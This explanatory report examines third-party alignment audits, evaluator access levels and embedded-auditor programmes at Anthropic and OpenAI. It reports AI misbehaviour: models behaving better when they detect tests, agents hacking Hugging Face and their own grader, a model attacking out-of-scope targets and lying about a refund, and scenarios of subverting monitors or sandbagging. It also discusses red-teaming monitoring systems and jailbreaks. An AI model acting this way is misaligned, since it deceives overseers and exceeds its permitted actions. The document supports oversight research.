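# Third-Party Alignment Audits and Interpretability Reports as Evidence for AI Developers, Boards and Governments

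## What a third-party alignment audit is and why it is in demand

In a third-party alignment audit, an organisation outside the company that trained an AI model investigates whether the model pursues aims, or shows behaviour, that the company did not intend. Many audits also examine the company's own account of the risk, checking whether its tests measured the right thing and whether its conclusions follow from the results. The company is called the developer and the outside organisation the auditor, although many writers say "evaluator" or "assessor" instead. There are a few dozen such organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Auditors include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit; Apollo Research, which works from the UK; and the British government's AI Security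 Institute.

The people who rely on an audit are often not the ones who commissioned it. The developer lets the auditor in and agrees the terms, because nobody else holds the model. The developer's engineers may rely on the result, but so may its board, a regulator or the public, and most of these people cannot rerun the tests. Critics quoted in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* see a conflict of interest in this arrangement. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two state laws on AI auditors, has heard evaluators say that they must be careful if they want developers to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. The comparison fits only in part,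 because METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, though it still needs developers' permission to see unreleased models.

Developers have their own reason to show auditors material they will not publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges it cannot publish everything about its safety work. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic offers auditors deep access and expects them to share evidence and reasoned conclusions in return. The public can then read the judgement of someone who saw the unpublished material. For its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR wrote a public report and a private one for each of the four participating companies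 (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). The companies chose which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control.

### The material an auditor works with

A language model consists largely of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step. Anyone who holds the weights can run, copy or change the model. When the model processes text, it uses the weights and the input to compute further numbers, called activations, which researchers study for signs of what the model represents at that moment. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in training, and an auditor can compare several checkpoints to see roughly when a behaviour appeared. The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. It is easy to read but may leave out things that influenced the answer. An interpretability report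 is a written account of what researchers found by examining a model's internal computations rather than its outputs.

Auditors also read the developer's own documents. A developer publishes a system card with a new model to report the model's tests and risks, though NPR notes that details of how the developer reached the results can be scant. In periodic risk reports, the developer argues how large the risks from its models are and why. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

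### Alignment audits and neighbouring kinds of assessment

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. For example, the nonprofit SecureBio tested the biology abilities of OpenAI's Astra model before its release. A high score does not indicate a fault in the model's aims, because even a perfectly obedient model may be able to help someone build a weapon.

An alignment audit examines what a model tends to do, including things nobody asked it to do. The AI Security Institute and Apollo Research both tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes what they and Anthropic found. The model was much better than its predecessors at recognising a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and it appeared to behave better when it did. About 13% of the time it called the testers out or refused to answer. Anthropic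 then suppressed patterns in the model's activations that seemed to represent that the scenarios were artificial. The model mentioned tests less often and in some cases misbehaved more, though it remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. A model can behave well just for the length of a test, but it cannot fake biological knowledge it lacks (though it might hide knowledge it has). A clean result in an alignment audit is therefore harder to interpret than a high score in a capability evaluation.

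Security tests target the safeguards around a model. In a test published in March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks red-teaming some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks with some independence. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to expose its flaws. The staff member found several new vulnerabilities, which showed that an agent might get past the monitors. An alignment audit is used to assess whether Claude would try to do so.

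A compliance review compares a company's conduct with a written standard, such as a law or the company's own policy. When Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an auditor in September 2026, it said that such evaluators could verify whether a developer keeps its safety commitments, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. A developer with a badly misaligned model could still pass such a review if its commitments didn't require the test that would have revealed the misalignment. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to meet a legal requirement.

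One team may do several of these jobs. Accenture's work at Anthropic also includes red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards, so the name of an engagement does not reliably show what the auditor examined.

### The functions of an outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes three functions that third-party assessments can serve in a developer's own safety process: confirmation, robustness and supplementation (*Third-Party Assessments*, 2025).

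Confirmation means checking the developer's own work within the developer's own framework. It takes three forms:

- In replication testing, the assessor runs the developer's evaluations again. Assessors seldom repeat everything; they concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They may find coding errors, biased scoring or a model whose answers change with small changes of wording. They need a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, which are often hard to get.
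- In a methodology review, the assessor asks whether a test measures what the developer claims. Questions about pathogens, for instance, may capture general microbiology more than the ability to make a weapon. The assessor does not rerun the test, and so misses errors that emerge only when it runs.
- In a holistic review, the assessor traces the developer's reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion about safety. Typical flaws are circular arguments, selective use of data and the treatment of absence of evidence as evidence of absence. The documents describe the safeguards as designed, which may differ from the safeguards in operation.

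In a robustness assessment, the assessor uses methods that the developer did not, such as an open-ended investigation or attacks on the safeguards with techniques that a malicious user would try. Supplementation provides the developer with expertise or staff that it lacks, for example to design a test in a specialised field. The Forum describes this last function as having less to do with evaluating claims about safety.

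To a reader outside the company, a successful replication shows that the developer reported its number correctly, but the test itself may still be poor. An independent method can expose a poor test, but its results are harder to compare. Supplementation is the least useful to an outside reader, since the assessor may simply be doing part of the developer's job. An alignment audit usually belongs under robustness when the auditor designs the tests, and under confirmation when the auditor reviews a risk report. The typology is limited as a general account of auditing because Frontier Model Forum members wrote it around their own frameworks and excluded regulatory compliance and broader auditing practices.

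### From a claim to a decision

An audit is useful to a board or a government only as part of a chain that runs from a claim to the evidence for it, a conclusion and a decision. The Forum's example of a claim is that a model "cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". The evidence might be the model's scores on laboratory questions, or the results of experts' attempts to get past its safeguards. The conclusion is a judgement of how far that evidence supports the claim, and under what assumptions. The decision is whether to release the model, delay it, add a safeguard or order more tests.

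The developer usually makes the claim and produces most of the evidence. The auditor checks that evidence, sometimes adds more, and reaches a conclusion. The developer's managers and board then make the decision, or a government does where the law gives it the power. Because different people are responsible for different steps, those making the decision may never see that an earlier step failed.

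METR (2026) found such a failure in May, when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and development, meaning AI systems that do AI research and so might speed up the arrival of more dangerous ones. Anthropic had relied in part on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also noted that Anthropic had relied substantially on unpublished internal test suites and monitoring, so ordinary readers could not see much of the other evidence. These findings do not establish that the risk was high or what Anthropic should have done about its models.

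### How the demand arose

Outside testing of AI models predates the current demand for it. In July 2024 Anthropic offered to pay outside organisations to build better evaluations and said that demand for good ones exceeded supply, according to *Anthropic cherche à financer une génération nouvelle et plus complète de benchmarks*. By the end of that year Apollo Research was testing models for developers, but no binding rule in the United States required companies to submit to such testing, according to Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*. In the Mint article, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, warned that without hard constraints a company in a race could easily convince itself to cut the work short.

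Auditors then went beyond red-teaming and began to review the developers' own arguments. By October 2025 METR was reviewing an Anthropic risk report using unpublished internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In June 2026, before the events that made compulsory audits a public issue, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other risks. He also wanted a government agency with the power to block dangerous models, as The Decoder reported.

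Those events began in July 2026, when a large group of agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to hack broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face was the victim, although Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes the episode as a joint project of the two companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. METR published an investigation on 26 August. Meta and Anthropic also disclosed incidents, and Anthropic had reported four cases by late September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links the political response to the disclosures by all three companies.

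The harm was small, but Amodei worried that a similar group with greater abilities might, within six to twelve months, be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). That is one executive's forecast, and the incident does not prove it. But the incident does show a gap in the usual kind of audit, in which an auditor examines the finished model shortly before release. The agents misbehaved during the developer's own testing, so such an auditor would have come too late.

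To address this gap, Amodei's 12 September essay proposed that each leading developer give a team of outside auditors ongoing access like an employee's. The auditors would check whether the company followed its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Amodei cited bank supervision, where officials sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to giving auditors this access without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that his company would do the same. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as also agreeing on the need to "pace the frontier". As Outlook India points out, however, his reply did not endorse the whole plan, which also called for limits on the rate of AI progress.

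Within a week, on 18 September, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded partner. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers published a letter the same day asking that such auditors be "meaningfully independent". The researchers wanted more than access, because an auditor working inside the company could still depend on it for business.

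The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed this voluntary agreement with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, who are listed in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies agreed to maintain controls on their models, have an internal team check those controls, work with an independent outside auditor, and give the reports from both to a board committee. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits.

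Developers want auditors for different purposes. Amodei wants embedded auditors to verify that companies have slowed down as promised. When METR's staff began working inside Anthropic in October, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described AI companies as presenting outside evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing it. Bauer-Kahan fears a third use, in which companies stage tests to reassure the public without really wanting to find problems. By November, Amodei was proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that legislation include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators.

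## Setting the scope of an audit and the auditor's access

Before an audit begins, the developer and the auditor agree on a question, the models and documents to examine, a place to work and a deadline. These terms limit what the auditor can find. An auditor who sees only the finished model cannot tell when in training it learned to cheat, and one who may speak only to approved staff is unlikely to hear from an engineer who noticed something odd.

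### The terms of an engagement

The developer usually proposes the subject and leaves much of the method to the auditor. In November 2025, OpenAI described its outside testing as open-ended work in which other organisations apply their own methods to a particular capability. For GPT-5, the subjects included offensive hacking, planning laboratory experiments, and scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims its developer does not share). Some assignments of 2026 are much narrower. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, according to Reuters. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similarly narrow task, in which the nonprofit laboratory will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by a trick instead of doing the task). A small team can examine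 a narrow question in depth, but it will probably miss a fault just outside that question.

The developer also picks the auditor, which is one reason experts doubt the independence of these reviews. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team before the work starts, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI has this power over auditors' teams in many cases. A developer has good reason to screen outsiders before showing them unreleased models, since they might pass secrets to a rival. But it could use the same power to reject a known critic, and outsiders could not easily tell which reason was behind the decision.

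The scope of an audit also includes which models the auditor examines. OpenAI stated in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final candidates for launch. Access to the final candidates matters because developers keep changing a model until late. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that the version an auditor receives some weeks before release may differ too much from the one the public gets. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the four participating companies instead provided their most capable internal models at the time, with the raw chains of thought, whether or not a release was near. This lets an auditor examine models that so far only the company's own staff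 use.

The terms also need to cover the software around the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) observes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. An agent also has scaffolding, the software it uses to call tools and work through a task in many steps. Charnock and colleagues note that scaffolding can change performance significantly even when the model stays the same, so testing the model alone may not show how well the agent that engineers run will perform.

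Auditors can do some of this work remotely, through an interface that leaves the weights on the developer's servers. Embedded auditors work inside the developer's offices and systems for weeks or months, so they can see code and records that the company would hesitate to send out. OpenAI tried this arrangement from 21 July to 11 August 2026, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher. They had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but someone accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

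The time allowed has ranged from days to months. Charnock and colleagues point out that Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the model's awareness of tests made it especially hard to judge. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers at first had two days on site at OpenAI, then were invited back twice, for a total of six days. Mother Jones reports that the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

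Charnock and colleagues argue that auditors given one to three weeks can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities, because they cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. A longer audit takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, and the code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

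The auditor and developer may still disagree after the audit begins. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If Transluce objects, it goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It may also approach the committee directly. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but the procedure includes no arbitrator from outside OpenAI's organisation. The auditor's main leverage is publicity, because Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected the conclusions.

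### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: what the auditor can do with the model, what the developer tells the auditor about it, and how much time the auditor has. They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. They intended this framework for tests of dangerous capabilities, but auditors can use many of the same methods to study a model's aims.

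**AL1** is black-box access with mostly basic information. The auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, including the chain of thought. The auditor also receives checkpoints and a "helpful-only" variant of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and can switch off the classifiers that filter the model's inputs and outputs. These let the auditor tell whether the model cannot do something or merely refuses. The developer also supplies the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model), a list of the model's tools, an outline of the training data, assertions about its internal test results and some detail about the safeguards. The auditor has at least 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues consider this level suitable for a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk.

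At AL1, the auditor can learn about the model only by sampling its answers, so it is easy to miss rare faults. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An auditor who reads 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 answers. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off a particular behaviour, is even harder to find because the auditor may never type the trigger.

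**AL2** is grey-box access, which adds a partial view of the model's workings. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). At AL2 the auditor can read the logarithms of these probabilities. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log P(answer | prompt) = Σₜ log P(tokenₜ | prompt, earlier tokens)

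The auditor can therefore calculate how likely a dangerous answer is, even if it would appear only once in 10,000 samples. This works for an answer the auditor can write down in advance, but less well for a broad behaviour such as deceiving a user, which can take countless forms.

At AL2 the auditor may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data the auditor chooses. This can bring out harmful behaviour that ordinary prompts do not. The developer also provides a detailed description of its evaluation methods, so the auditor can judge whether a reassuring score came from a weak test. The minimum time is again 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues recommend AL2 for releases with large jumps in capability, and argue that leading developers could provide it now without serious security risks.

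**AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information. The auditor can read and alter the model's activations, and can use gradients, which measure how a small change inside the model would affect its output. The auditor can also fine-tune the model towards a goal the auditor chooses and inspect the safety classifiers directly. With this access, the auditor can search for internal representations of lying, for example, or disturb the activations to see whether a hidden behaviour emerges. The developer provides a detailed breakdown of the training data, along with full reports and transcripts of its internal tests, so that the auditor can check the published results against them. The work takes more than 20 working days. AL3 also carries the greatest risk that someone could reconstruct parts of the model. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had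 piloted white-box access on a closed model.

Developers can combine the levels, such as by giving an auditor deep access to a model but little information about it. But Charnock and colleagues warn that one kind of access often cannot replace another. For example, an auditor with the complete training data may still need to look inside the model to find a backdoor.

The scale covers access to the model and documents about it, but not interviews with staff, internal messages or the developer's training code. This is a gap for alignment audits, because evidence of a model's misbehaviour during training or internal use may appear in those places. Transluce's pilot is also hard to place on the scale. Its access to models is close to AL1, with raw chains of thought from a handful of models, at least one of them internal. Its access to documents goes further, and includes safety case documentation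 and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs.

### The programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI

The evaluator programme that Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 has three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions, which they may dispute in public. Those in the highest tier also get access similar to an employee's. METR is the only auditor in the highest tier, with six of its staff taking part. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and may receive more access after its current review.

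UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that the six have Anthropic laptops. It also says the company encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. That encouragement may be as useful as the laptops, because auditors cannot request a document they do not know exists.

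OpenAI signed four separate agreements instead of setting up tiers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developer. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in one large training run and test OpenAI's monitoring, and Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

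Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will embed researchers at OpenAI to help monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, remarks that this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's assignment is mostly what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, unlike the other three.

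| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Structure | Three tiers of access and publication rights | Four agreements, each with its own scope |
| Auditors | METR (highest tier), SecureBio (lowest tier); work with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, at an early stage | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR, Transluce |
| People and time | Six METR staff | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December |
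| Subject | METR: Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. SecureBio: one chapter of a risk report | Apollo: subversion by models. Goodfire: training runs. METR: one training run, and monitoring. Transluce: OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Systems and records | METR: roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see | A selection for each auditor, which may include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems |
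| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI decides on extra access for Transluce, and may withhold information from Apollo on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
| Talks with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR | Apollo may speak with approved employees, and must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with others |

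The contrast is greatest between METR's position at Anthropic and the four assignments at OpenAI, but SecureBio's review at Anthropic is as narrow as any assignment on OpenAI's list. Reports also differ on what METR can see at Anthropic. Reuters reports that customer data, privileged information and model architecture are off limits, whereas UA.News reports that Anthropic may ask METR to remove these three categories from a report. If METR cannot see the architecture, its access falls short of AL3 in that respect.

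An auditor with wide access also needs enough staff to use it. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. Large banks, whose supervision Anthropic cites as a parallel, have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Krell expects METR's staff to use most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents while also trying to design their own tests. He was commenting from outside and did not know how METR would divide the work. Still, the six days at OpenAI in the summer showed how quickly the material can exceed what the staff are able to read.

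### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's assignment is the most fully described of the four at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines subversion as a model's attempt to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. Examples include a coding agent secretly weakening the program that monitors it and an agent tampering with the next model's training data.

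Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that OpenAI has asked Apollo to assess. In substance they are:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- If a model reasoned its way to subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

The claim about training concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. This gives a model an incentive to subvert oversight if evading it leads to better scores. Apollo can look for such cases in the training data and in records of OpenAI's interventions, and can compare checkpoints to see whether the tendency grows. Earlier joint work by Apollo and OpenAI showed that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what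 the grader rewards over what users asked for or what OpenAI's leadership said it wanted. That behaviour falls well short of sabotaging a monitor, but it shows that training can make a model depart from its developer's stated wishes.

To test the claim about evaluations and red-teaming, Apollo has to try hard to provoke subversion. One clear success would refute the claim, but a failure is harder to interpret, because the team may have chosen the wrong scenarios or the model may have recognised them as tests. Apollo and OpenAI have shown that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how it behaves.

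Internal use offers evidence from real work the models did for OpenAI's staff, rather than from tests. For this evidence, Apollo depends on OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, so an attempt that the monitors missed could be missing from the record. If a model could plan subversion without leaving any readable sign of it, the absence of recorded attempts would provide little reassurance. Readers of Apollo's results would therefore benefit from starting with the claim about detectable reasoning, which is last on the list.

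In its announcement, Apollo presents the same four points as open questions, such as whether training incentivises subversion. OpenAI phrases them as claims in its own favour and says the assessments complement its safety cases, where such claims serve as steps in the argument. The difference in wording need not affect the work if Apollo tries to refute the claims rather than merely collect support for them.

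The work has two stages, and Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and one on the remaining three claims. In the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones, together with relevant training data, evaluation results and researchers who can explain them. Apollo could refute the claim about training with evidence from a single checkpoint, but because it will see only a selection, it could not confirm the claim for training runs it never saw. Apollo has secured the right to explain such limits publicly. Its use of what employees say will depend partly on attestation, a formal statement in which OpenAI confirms a fact.

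### The dispute over employee-level access

OpenAI's announcement drew criticism because Altman had promised more in September, when he said that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which Boise State Public Radio republished. Von Arx wants interviews because employees tell outsiders what they are missing. Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. None of the assessors can read staff discussions on Slack, the company's internal messaging service.

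Tomek Korbak objected to the basic design, arguing that embedded auditing will achieve its aims only if auditors have an employee's access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's promise an overstatement that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and was one of three safety employees the company later dismissed. He may bear a grudge over his dismissal, but he knows from experience what outside investigators need.

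His distinction is the central issue. An auditor with a specific job can test a claim somebody has already thought to make, but an employee with broad access may come across a problem nobody thought to look for. For example, an auditor assigned to review OpenAI's alignment tests would have had little reason to look at the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, defended the programme, saying that the assessors had deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, and that these were the most important ones for assessing key safety claims. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not yet on the approved list.

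A limited start has some merit, because a team of six cannot read everything and a definite question helps it finish in four months. Those are reasons to focus the auditors' work, not to stop employees outside the approved list from speaking to them freely. The absence of a standard is also only a partial defence, because the AI Evaluator Forum had already published AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations and which Transluce will use to document the terms of its pilot. AEF-1 does not define employee-level access, but OpenAI had a working example in Anthropic's arrangement with METR, then a month old.

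On the published terms, OpenAI has so far not kept Altman's promise to give auditors access like an employee's, though it may still do so. The most telling evidence comes from Transluce, one of OpenAI's own partners, which states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers all four auditors credible, but he also concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The Accord's condition of an independent outside auditor is much easier to meet than the pledge. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, after their pilot, but have not settled the details.

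In October 2026 METR set out how an auditor might assess the alignment of a developer's agents and work out the worst outcomes those agents could plausibly cause. Mother Jones quotes its recommendation that outside experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". This would include the training code and the company's simulation tools. In the same month METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and to let auditors disclose any limits on their access.

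OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment at the company would be less expansive than this proposal. The first phase covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR can query relevant checkpoints from that run and read records of what the model did in training and tests, and of OpenAI's monitoring for misalignment. Within those limits, METR sets its own priorities and can change direction as it learns more, so it has more freedom than an auditor working through a fixed list of tests. It may well find misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed and establish roughly when that misbehaviour began.

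Finding the cause could be harder. An auditor with the training code and simulation tools could repeat part of the training with one element changed, such as the rule for scoring a task, and see whether the misbehaviour disappeared. OpenAI's description of METR's alignment assessment does not mention training code, although OpenAI says assessors may receive source code where an evaluation needs it. If METR does not get the code, it will have to infer the cause from the records or rely on OpenAI's engineers to run the experiment.

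## Testing how a model behaves

To test a model's alignment, auditors usually put it in a situation where it could gain from misbehaving and count how often it does so. They can do this with black-box access, though they learn more if they can read the chain of thought. The resulting rate can mislead if the scenario was confusing, the grader made mistakes or the model realised that the scenario was not real.

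### From a scenario to a rate

The auditor defines the misconduct precisely enough for a grader to recognise it in a transcript, then writes a scenario that rewards it. OpenAI (2025) describes several scenarios it designed with Apollo Research. In one, an agent can access a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it, and then finds that using it would achieve a much better outcome. In another, the agent is rewriting an evaluation script and knows that its research funding depends on the success rate staying low. It could keep the rate down by planting a bug that looks like an honest mistake.

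A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may keep its promise in one run and break it in the next. OpenAI therefore ran each scenario 100 times, checking whether the model took the forbidden action and whether it lied about it afterwards.

Auditors often use another model as the grader because people would take too long to read thousands of long transcripts, but the grader can make mistakes. In one OpenAI test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), Anthropic's Claude models matched OpenAI's o3 only after OpenAI accounted for the automatic grader's errors.

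The auditor also has to rule out innocent explanations. An agent that breaks its promise may have lost track of it or misread the rule. To check, the auditor can change a single feature of the scenario and run it again. If the agent uses a forbidden tool just as often when the tool brings no benefit, confusion is a better explanation than temptation. The auditor can also state the rule more plainly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 once the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. Most of the misconduct therefore depended on an unclear rule. The misconduct is still a serious fault, because real instructions are often unclear.

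The scenario's wording can also encourage the misconduct. Andon Labs, an outside tester, had Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending machine business, and the model lied to a customer about a $3.50 refund. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model notes that its instructions were to do "what it takes" to maximise profits. Anthropic wasn't certain how much this wording mattered. Running the same simulation with milder instructions would help show how much it did.

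Finally, the auditor reports the rate along with the number of runs and the conditions. An average over several scenarios can hide large differences between them. OpenAI used 13 scenarios. A model that misbehaved every time in one scenario and never in the other 12 would average 7.7%, the same as a model that misbehaved 7.7% of the time in all 13. OpenAI therefore also counted, for each model, how many scenarios had a rate of zero, how many had a rate below 5%, and how many had a rate below 50%.

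### Automated audits

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, so developers and auditors now have models do much of the work. In Anthropic's system, an auditor model receives a short "seed" instruction describing a concern to investigate in a target model. It then writes the target's system prompt, plays the user, and invents tools and their outputs. If an approach fails, it can rewind the conversation and try another. A filter checks the auditor model's inventions for needlessly unrealistic details, and a scoring model then grades the transcript for traits such as deceiving the user or intending sabotage.

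For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran about 770 seed instructions three times each, producing roughly 2,400 investigations. It also ran a more open-ended search. In each round, 20 auditor agents worked in parallel, pooled their findings and received 20 new directions. After about 50 rounds, the agents had found, among other things, that the model reliably refused plain requests for instructions to make controlled substances but occasionally complied when the request used molecular formulas. A human team might well not have tried using molecular formulas.

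The auditor and scorer in the main audit were both versions of Claude, so they may share blind spots with the model they were testing. Anthropic partly addressed this by also testing Opus 4.6 with Petri, its open-source version of the system. These tests used auditor models from Anthropic and OpenAI and averaged the scores given by three models from three developers. Opus 4.6 still scored best or close to best among the models compared.

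Anthropic acknowledges two further weaknesses of average scores. They do not distinguish a rare but severe failure from a common, mild one, and they do not reliably distinguish an erratic model from one that consistently pursues an unwanted aim. The second distinction is the one an alignment audit most needs to make. In an exercise with models that deliberately engaged in sabotage, Anthropic needed human reviewers to tell some of them apart from unreliable ones.

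### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025 the two companies ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. Each relaxed some of the safety filters around its models so that the other could test the underlying models. The companies were competitors, but each had testing expertise that few outside auditors could match.

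*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. An auditor model worked from 250 seed prompts and held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns with each model, plus 250 longer ones of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 scored the transcripts without knowing which model it was grading, unless the model identified itself. Bowman and colleagues found no egregious misalignment in any model from either company. On most tests, o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's best models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or endorse their bad ideas.

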